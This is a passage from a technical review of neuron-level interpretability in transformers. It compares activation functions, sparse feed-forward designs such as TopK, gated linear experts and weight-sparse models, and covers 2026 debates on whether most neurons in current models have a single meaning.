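| Reproduce the prediction when all others are zeroed | 8 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The alternatives to GELU do better in the first three rows, especially when Oskin traces the inputs back. In the last row, however, the GELU model needs the fewest components to reproduce a prediction. These are the smallest sets that Oskin's search found, and the search failed on some predictions for each model, so smaller sets may exist. The results are too mixed to conclude that an order-preserving function makes a model's computations smaller.

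The change to attention is a bigger concern here than it was for overlap, because the components counted include attention channels. No experiment separates the effect of changing these channels from the effect of changing the neurons.

### A ReLU model from another organisation

Oskin looked for the same effects in 12 models released by other organisations. OPT, the only one that uses ReLU, has the least cancellation between components that push the predicted token up and components that push it down. Oskin measured cancellation by dividing the number of components needed to reach 90% of all pushes, regardless of direction, by the number needed to reach 90% of the net push. This ratio was 106 for OPT and between 264 and 1,102 for the other models. Among the models Oskin trained, it was 98 for ReLU and 452 for GELU.

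This is good evidence that ReLU reduces cancellation, probably because many of its neurons output exactly zero. But it provides little evidence that preserving the order of inputs does so, because the sigmoid and softplus models, whose activation functions also preserve order, had ratios of 401 and 456, close to GELU's. OPT's neurons were also not especially selective. Only 11% concentrated their response on a few tokens more strongly than nearly all random directions did, the lowest share of any model in the study.

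### Adding a new association

The dip in the GELU curve makes neurons harder to read but easier to edit. Oskin set a spare neuron's input weights to detect one token and its output vector to promote another. An edit counted as successful if it put the promoted token in the model's top ten predictions after the detected token, did not promote it elsewhere and raised the overall loss by less than 10%. This worked in 25% of attempts with GELU and in at most 1% with the other functions.

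The sigmoid and softplus neurons fail mainly because their output is never zero, so they add some of the new output vector at every position. With a pre-activation of zero, for example, a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 and a softplus neuron 0.69. The sigmoid edit improved the promoted token's rank about twelvefold on text where it should have had no effect. ReLU neurons can output zero, but in these edits they produced only about a ninth of the GELU neuron's output. Making them strong enough to work damaged the model's other predictions.

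Oskin tried two repairs. One gives the neuron a threshold that its input must exceed, and the other adjusts the output vectors of other neurons to cancel the leak. The GELU model needed only the threshold, which raised its success rate to 75%. The neuron's remaining output below the threshold was slightly negative, so it made the promoted token less likely elsewhere. The other models needed both repairs and reached only 27–36%.

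When Oskin strengthened a token's link to a neuron that was already in use, the largest increase in the token's logit was 3.3–3.9 with GELU and 6.3–9.3 with the sigmoid or softplus. The sigmoid and softplus also usually disturbed other predictions less.

### Whether the curve pulls features onto neurons

If features don't line up with neurons, predicting a neuron's inputs accurately may only produce a precise description of a mixture of features. George Bird has tested whether the activation function causes features to line up in small image networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it.

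In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird compared two versions of tanh, an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. The standard version acts on each neuron separately. The second shortens the whole vector without changing its direction, so it treats all directions alike. Both turn (3, 0) into about (1, 0), but (3, 3) becomes about (1, 1) under the standard version and about (0.7, 0.7) under the second.

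Bird trained five networks with each version of tanh on a set of small photographs. With standard tanh, the vectors in an 18-neuron layer gathered into narrow beams along the neurons' axes or diagonally between them, while with the other version they stayed much more evenly spread. No activation function came before this layer to push the vectors into those positions directly, so training must have arranged them to suit the functions in later layers.

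This is strong evidence that an activation function can organise what a network represents around its neurons. But a feature on a diagonal activates two neurons equally, so each neuron doesn't necessarily get one feature. Preliminary results suggest that networks with the standard version rebuild images less accurately.

The optimiser can also make the axes matter. Researchers suspect that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does this. Bird avoided this complication in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by using gradient descent with momentum. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the axes of a small matrix-fitting problem changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but didn't change the solution found by ordinary gradient descent. Across 12 such problems, the original axes gave no better results on average than the rotated ones.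 Adam's solution therefore depends on the axes, but this experiment provides no evidence that Adam aligns meaningful features with them.

De Varda and colleagues found a weak preference for the original axes when they matched language models with one another, and found it again when they compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Randomly rotating the axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of scans and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both sets. The best rotation they could find matched better than the original axes, so the preference is far from complete. They did not vary the activation function or the optimiser, and the residual stream has no activation function of its own, so its preference could come from either. Running the same test on the neurons of Oskin's models, which share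 an optimiser, could show whether the activation function has an effect in language models.

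## Feed-forward layers rebuilt for sparsity

Some researchers have changed more of the feed-forward layer than its activation function. Their designs variously let only a few neurons fire, pick a few from a very large pool, remove the activation function, or set most of the weights to zero. The reported gains in interpretability are often larger than SoLU's, but they come from much smaller models and simpler text.

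### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A TopK layer computes every pre-activation, applies ReLU, keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero:

W_out · TopK(ReLU(W_in · x))

With K = 2, pre-activations of (5, 4, 3, 2) become (5, 4, 0, 0). SoLU turns the same numbers into about (3.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1). LayerNorm can later enlarge SoLU's small values, but rescaling a zero still gives zero.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The models differed in width and in K, the number of neurons per layer that can fire on a token, and seven had no TopK step. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight can fire on any token.

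To measure interpretability, they picked 100 neurons at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. It then used only the description to sort 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. The score is the share of passages it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
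|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the TopK model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the TopK model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| TopK, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The TopK model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. This understates the gap, because even a useless description would score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the TopK model's score is about three and a half times the dense model's (0.366 against 0.105). Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since widening the dense model eightfold added only 0.06 and applying TopK added another 0.2.

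The comparison is fairer than SoLU's ratings in one respect, because TopK removes weak activations from the computation, while SoLU with LayerNorm mainly hid them from the raters. But the test sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so the score is poor evidence about the weak activations that TopK keeps.

Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 random neurons and found a clear theme for each, but some of the weaker activations don't fit. One neuron fires most strongly on "good" and "great", and at about a tenth of its maximum on "fun" and "sure", which plausibly extend the theme. Another fires on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its maximum, it fires on words such as "that", "it" and "in", and only some of those sentences lead up to a surprise. Features can therefore still go unnoticed at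 low activations, though only in the eight neurons that stay active on each token.

The TopK model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. Making an already sparse model sparser takes a smaller increase, and the researchers estimate that cutting K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width. The share of dead neurons also rose with width, from 3.5% in the main model to 22.9% in a model twice as wide, even though training restarted neurons that almost never fired.

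A few neurons are often enough to reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It retains about 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons are set to zero, and about 20% when only those 11 are set to zero. In 15 of 16 such examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to retain 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. But neurons that can reproduce a prediction aren't always necessary for it. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in one sentence, yet removing them left 90% of the probability, so other neurons must support the same word.

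### Using a sparse model to test other methods

Researchers can't normally check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the units that a model uses, because nobody knows what those units are. In a TopK layer, the neurons' output vectors are a natural candidate, since the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight of them. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of total and active features, so it could in principle have recovered every output vector exactly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest learned direction was only 0.47. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations well with directions the layer doesn't use.

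They also trained an ordinary, dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. By their measure, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One combined parts of the body after "own" with expressions of time after "upon". The figure of 150 is probably too high, because the measure averages a dense neuron's activation over all tokens on which a given sparse neuron fires, and up to seven other sparse neurons fire on the same tokens. But the weights also support the finding that dense neurons mix sparse ones. A dense neuron's weight vectors resembled a weighted average of the corresponding sparse ones, with a typical cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The superposition hypothesis explains mixed neurons in this way, and here the features were learned from text rather than chosen by an experimenter. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training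 produces mixed neurons in the same way, because the dense layer learned only to copy a sparse one.

### Choosing from a large pool of linear neurons

A TopK layer computes thousands of pre-activations and then discards nearly all of them. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this work by splitting the feed-forward layer into separate networks, called experts, and using a router to pick a few for each token. Many large models now work this way. Korznikov and colleagues point out that neurons inside the chosen experts can still have several meanings. The choice of experts may reduce this, since Herbst and colleagues found in April 2026 that neurons tend to have fewer meanings in models that activate a smaller share of their experts.

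Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes this to an extreme. Each expert is a single neuron, and it has no activation function. A selected neuron adds

g · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the residual stream, where g is the score that got the neuron selected. Neurons that the gate doesn't select add nothing.

Scoring every neuron separately would be slow, so the gate builds each neuron's score from one entry in each of two short lists. Two lists of 100 entries cover 10,000 neurons with 200 calculations. The layer has 16 separate pools and picks eight neurons from each. With 10,000 neurons per pool, 128 of the layer's 160,000 neurons (0.08%) are active on any token.

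Schug compared this layer with ordinary, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers in models of up to four billion parameters, giving each the same number of arithmetic operations. The new layer improved perplexity at all four compute budgets. Adding an activation function to its neurons made perplexity worse. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without one, 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. The neurons seem not to need an activation function because the selection step is already non-linear.

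Although the models are compared at equal arithmetic, the sparse ones need more memory because they have more parameters for each operation. Current chips are also much better at dense calculations. Schug notes that the comparison doesn't translate directly into training time.

The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. For each token, Schug recorded which neurons the gate selected and their scores, then looked for other tokens with a similar selection. The closest matches for "dog" included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. The matches for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection. Schug doesn't report the same comparison for an ordinary layer. Its activations would probably also be similar for similar words, so these results don't show that sparse selection made the layer easier to understand.

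A second experiment tested whether the selection affects recall of simple facts. Schug took pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, such as "turtle" and "slow". While the model processed "The turtle was", Schug replaced its gating scores with those from the same sentence containing a different noun. The input to the selected neurons was otherwise unchanged.

The effect of a swap is the share of the gap between the two sentences that it closes. If the logit of "slow" is 4 above that of the other adjective in the turtle sentence and 4 below it in the other sentence, a swap that reduces the lead to 2 closes a quarter of the 8-point gap. The effects were moderate, and they were larger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun. The second layer had the largest effect of any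 single layer, but swapping all four together had a much larger one. Other parts of the model, such as the word vectors, may hold some of the same information.

These experiments test the selected neurons as a set and don't score them individually. In the larger models, up to 128 neurons can be active at once, so a feature could be spread over several. Each neuron can also subtract its output vector, as a SwiGLU neuron can. Only selected neurons affect the output, but one can have a weak effect that a list of its strongest activations would miss.

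### Bilinear layers

If the set of selected neurons stays fixed, each of Schug's neurons multiplies two linear readings of the input, because the gating score is linear too. A bilinear layer does this with all its neurons and selects none of them. Each neuron adds

(w₁ · x) · (w₂ · x) · v

which is a SwiGLU neuron with the Swish function removed.

Without an activation function, the weights alone determine how inputs combine. Suppose the input contains two features with strengths a and b, and a neuron's two readings are a + b and a − b. Their product is a² − b², so the first feature always raises the output, the second always lowers it, and neither changes the effect of the other. In a SwiGLU neuron, each feature's effect would also depend on where the gate's reading falls on the Swish curve.

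A whole bilinear layer's contribution to any chosen output can also be described by a table with one number for each pair of input dimensions, and the table is the same for every text. For a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, the table has about 500,000 distinct entries. Researchers can use standard linear algebra to break it into a few main patterns without running the model on any text. Barez and colleagues list Pearce and colleagues' work on bilinear layers among attempts to make models interpretable by design.

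This approach makes neurons less important rather than easier to interpret. Two neurons that compute a² and −b² can replace one that computes (a + b)(a − b) without changing the output, so the neurons are only one of several ways to write the same function. A bilinear layer would therefore not necessarily do better on a test like the one for the TopK model. It also suppresses no interactions, so weak ones appear in the table at their true size, although there may be very many. But the table's rows and columns are directions in the residual stream, and if features overlap there, each entry mixes several features.

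Barez and colleagues describe a related design, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, whose units are whole matrices. For example, one matrix might add numbers by rotating a vector. That could describe arithmetic more directly than a list of features would, but a large matrix is difficult to interpret.

### Setting most weights to zero

A neuron with thousands of connections is difficult to understand even if it fires rarely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections. After each training step, their method sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only the strongest quarter of activations at each point, because some activation sparsity helped but too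 much worsened the results.

The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with all other units fixed at their average activations. Such a set and its connections form a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar overall loss.

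The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer produce two signals when the quotation opens. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quotation, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the mark the model predicts. The circuit has only 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough for a person to check each one.

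Another circuit determines whether to close one or two square brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The average is higher inside a nested list, so a weaker activation indicates a list that isn't nested. If the circuit works this way, the average should fall in a long list and the model should close too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit is not only a quirk of sparse training.

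Some units in the circuits are less clear because they also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text. On harder tasks, the model often spreads a concept over several units that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues say this happens much less than in dense models. Features can therefore still be hard to identify, but the small number of connections limits where they can come from and what they can affect.

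A small circuit may also fail to reflect how the model normally does the task. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit badly damages performance on the task. They also acknowledge that fixing the units outside the circuit at their average activations is a lenient test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces those units' activations with values from other text.

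Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to reach the efficiency of dense ones. They propose using sparse models to study dense ones, and have trained sparse models alongside linear maps that translate between the two. In one test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other mark.

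### Explaining single weights

With so few weights left, it is reasonable to ask what each one does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function of nearby tokens.

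The test of a rule keeps a weight at zero except where the rule applies. The rule passes if restoring the weight in those places undoes at least 75% of the damage caused by zeroing it everywhere, and restoring it only in the other places undoes no more than 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" passed almost perfectly. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably high average score on ten samples of new text.

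| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (mixed text) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they share a design and training text. Rules about nearby tokens may suit Python better than ordinary prose, which could help the OpenAI model. The percentages can also differ by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

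Drori's sparse model has a higher percentage of explained nonzero weights than the dense model, but fewer explained weights per 1,000. About 98% of its weights are zero, so out of every 1,000 weights, about 20 are nonzero and two of those pass, compared with 15 in the dense model. The sparse model's advantage is that it leaves about 18 weights unexplained instead of 985. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which need none.

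About a quarter of the weights in the sparse models passed, and weights with larger effects were easier to explain. The weights that failed may do too little to measure, or may depend on something the rules can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The method can also reveal detail within a neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model fires on numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Even a good rule only partly explains a weight, because it describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

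### Comparing the designs

Bilinear layers are missing from this table because nothing in them is sparse.

| Design | What is sparse | Largest models tested | Interpretability result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Active neurons (8 of 8,192) | Five layers, children's stories | Description score of 0.87, against 0.61 for a dense model of equal loss | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
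| Sparsely gated linear neurons | Active neurons (under 0.1% in the largest models) | Four billion parameters for perplexity, four layers for interpretability | Related words select similar neurons, with a moderate effect on recall | Better perplexity at equal compute, but more memory |
| Weight-sparse | Weights (about 1 in 1,000 nonzero) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, Python code | Circuits 16 times smaller, and 10–15% of nonzero weights explained | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

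SoLU's gain persisted in models of up to 12 billion parameters and shrank only at 64 layers, so success in models with four or five layers is weak evidence about large ones. The TopK result seems especially likely to depend on its simple text. Even when only one neuron in a layer can fire at a time, training rewards mixing meanings within neurons if contexts outnumber them. Children's stories use a small vocabulary and repeat the same situations, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to cover much of what they contain. Ordinary web text contains far more to represent, so the gain would probably shrink unless the layers became much wider.

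Weight-sparse models provide some evidence in the other direction. Gao and colleagues found that larger models had smaller circuits at the same loss. But they made the models wider without adding layers, so this doesn't test whether depth weakened SoLU. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Schug's layer has the best chance of being used in large models, since developers don't have to give up performance at the same compute. But there is the least evidence about its individual neurons. Running the 100-neuron description test on the four-billion-parameter models, and on dense models trained with the same compute, would show whether extreme sparsity still makes neurons easier to interpret on ordinary text.

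## How many neurons of ordinary models have one meaning

Every design that forces sparsity requires training a new model, usually at extra cost. That cost would be hard to justify if the neurons of ordinary models were already readable. Counts published in 2023 suggested that almost none were. In 2026, teams at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic separately published evidence that neurons are far more readable than those counts implied. Other researchers disputed how much this evidence proves.

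### The low counts of 2023

Bricken and colleagues scored neurons from their one-layer ReLU model on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them, roughly 5,200, interpretable by its most generous measure. About a fifth as many reached a correlation score of 0.8, so the count depended heavily on how strict the criterion was.

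Neither count is a good guide to current models. The one-layer model had only 512 neurons to represent everything it had learned about text. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and poor explanations caused some of its low scores. Still, the counts fitted the view that neurons were the wrong thing to study, and that view lasted. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still started from the assumption, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

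### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues started with the task of making a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how far the logit of the right verb form ("have") exceeded that of the wrong one ("has"). Then they looked for a small set of neurons that would preserve this gap while every other neuron stayed fixed at its average activation.

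If the gap is 4 in the intact model and 0 when all the neurons are fixed, a set that keeps the gap at 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the chosen neurons and checking that the gap disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

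Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, partly because researchers had compared them with the layer's output, after multiplication by W_out, instead of the neurons' activations. The output is a vector in the residual stream, where no activation function singles out the axes, and circuits made from its coordinates needed about 100 times as many units.

The rest of the difference came from how researchers estimated each neuron's importance. The usual methods trace slopes back through the model, but slopes can be misleading where the activation curve bends. For example, a SiLU gate with an input of −1.28 outputs −0.28, but the slope there is zero because the curve is at its minimum. A method that uses the plain slope would therefore assign no importance to whatever feeds that gate. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats SiLU on a given input as multiplication by a fixed number,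 which is 0.22 in this example. With RelP, neurons performed as well as autoencoder features.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method identified 257 important neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas and saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

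This is good evidence that a few neurons can carry a recognisable step of reasoning, but it doesn't show what share of neurons have one meaning. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may be harder to label. A neuron in the verb circuit could also do something unrelated on other text, which a test on short template sentences would not reveal.

### The 90% estimate

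Cammarata made the boldest claim, in an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated neurons, he estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, often alongside minor jobs close to it. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

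He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one narrow pattern and then related ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training would think it had unrelated meanings.

Superposition explains the same neuron differently. If a network shares neurons between features simply because they rarely occur together, the combination of features in a neuron is close to arbitrary. If neurons instead gain new meanings as offshoots of existing ones, a chain of intermediate steps should connect the meanings, and researchers can look for it by following the neuron through training. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the best-known polysemantic neurons. He retrained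 it, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find and saw them take on meanings close to those they already had.

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who doubts the essay's main conclusions, likes this part of it. In one of the essay's examples, a neuron first detects meadows. When the network later learns about dogs, the neuron may start to help detect them, because people often photograph dogs on meadows. The idea needs a stricter test than a few such histories. A person can link almost any two things given enough steps, so it would help to know how often raters find an equally convincing chain between meanings taken from two different neurons.

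Cammarata also reinterprets the examples that made polysemanticity famous. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shape common to the cat faces and car fronts that activated one neuron, and found none. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Olah and colleagues had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, writes that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network wasn't storing cars there. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost no neurons had been interpretable, but 99–100% became easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

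*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises later parts of the essay, which describe layers that Cammarata restricted to very few neurons. The neurons seemed to stay readable and did not take on unrelated concepts. Heimersheim objects that small layers are the wrong place to look for superposition, because it works well only in layers with many neurons. A network could avoid superposition in a layer of ten neurons and still rely on it in a layer of thousands.

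Other researchers were less enthusiastic, according to the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who had worked on SoLU, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far.

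### Weak activations, modes and descriptions

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, with Cammarata as a co-author, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

If the model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, several times the roughly 0.01 nats that separated most SoLU models from ordinary ones. But 2.9% is still small for a model that was not trained to work without its weak activations. The damage to the model's reasoning was worse than the average rise suggests, and reasoning recovered when the researchers restored the double-negative activations.

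Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons had driven each firing and which later neurons it had affected, rather than judging whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. They call a group of firings with similar connections a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had only a few. The researchers concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

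Grouping firings by connections puts two passages on unrelated subjects in the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both, even if a reader of top-activating examples would separate them. It can also put two passages on the same subject in different modes. So the finding that most neurons have one main mode is about how the model uses a neuron, which is related to, but not the same as, having one meaning in the ordinary sense.

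Finally, AI agents investigated individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any replacement could undo.
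- Agents used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least informative of these results because random text is easy to rule out. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A judge who knew only about Colorado would do very well at telling the neuron's passages from random text, but would never learn about the tornadoes and might also accept passages about Utah. A test that used near misses instead of random text would be harder and more useful.

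The 73% is more impressive, since it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But the score is relative to the best possible replacement, so it can overstate how much of the damage is undone. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058, or 58% of the full damage. The simulation also covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues find that stronger firings have more effect on the model and are easier to describe precisely. This supports the descriptions of strong firings but leaves the weak ones about as unclear as before.

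### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, and found that the two can differ. One of their neurons adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages that activate it make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, since computer security and the New Testament are unrelated, but it contributes one simple thing. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention the name.

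A neuron has only one output vector, so in both contexts it adds a multiple of the same thing. But that one vector could itself contain several concepts. To read it, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Gurnee and others introduced in 2026. Projecting an output vector v straight onto the vocabulary misses what later layers do with it, so the J-lens puts another matrix between v and the unembedding matrix W_U:

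W_U · J · v

The matrix J describes how a small change to the residual stream at that layer changes the model's later output, averaged over many prompts and positions. The result is again one number per token, but it now includes the typical indirect effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In toy models where neurons are scarce, the best use of one can be to promote both a token that matters in Python code and another that matters in romance novels. Such a neuron would contribute two unrelated concepts every time it fired, so if these neurons were common in real models, the share should have been well above 1%.

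This 1% can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons. It also covers only meanings that a neuron has at once, so it leaves out neurons whose positive and negative activations have unrelated functions, since a neuron can't have both signs on the same token. The J-lens mainly reads single tokens, so it could miss a second concept that no single token expresses. It could also miss one that matters only in unusual contexts. Barez and colleagues note that the lens works best within a certain range of layers and becomes uninformative near the end of the model.

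The same study addressed two other common objections to using neurons to interpret models. One is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. The study confirmed this, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

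Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. For these uses, a researcher only has to find some useful neurons, so not every neuron needs to have one meaning. Finding them in this study took no labels or extra training.

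### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's measurements of weak activations came from a single model. inneratom-ai repeated them on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept the strongest activations on every token and found how many they needed to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In every family of dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose:

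| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers and the circuits of 100 or 200 neurons come from different tests. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine whether the model predicts "have" or "has", with all other neurons held at their average values. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text nearly as well as before. Explaining why a model chose one word over another may take a few hundred neurons, while a complete account of the prediction could take hundreds of thousands.

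Part of the rise may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter, at about 0.07 nats for a model with a loss of 2.5 compared with 0.10 nats for one with a loss of 3.5. This difference is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

The post's data do not establish the claim in its title, *LLMs are not already clean*, because a larger model may take more into account at each token while using neurons that each have one meaning. The study does show that reading a whole prediction neuron by neuron gets harder as models get larger, even if every neuron is easy to read. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

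The researchers also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when they count all its active neurons. The 7.8% covers only the experts that the router chooses, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons. The model also has a shared expert that is always on, which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same budget.

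Expert routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only computer code, one of its neurons may seem to respond only to brackets in code because the expert never receives brackets from other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

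Even if the same holds there, the neurons would still be selective in use, since they never affect the tokens the router sends elsewhere. But that selectivity would come from the router, so we should not expect it from a dense model with the same activation function.

### Whether neurons still share features

Models could use superposition even if many of their neurons have a single meaning. Heimersheim thinks it more likely than not that they do, mainly because language models seem to perform more separate computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. He sees no way for them to do this if every neuron has a single meaning.

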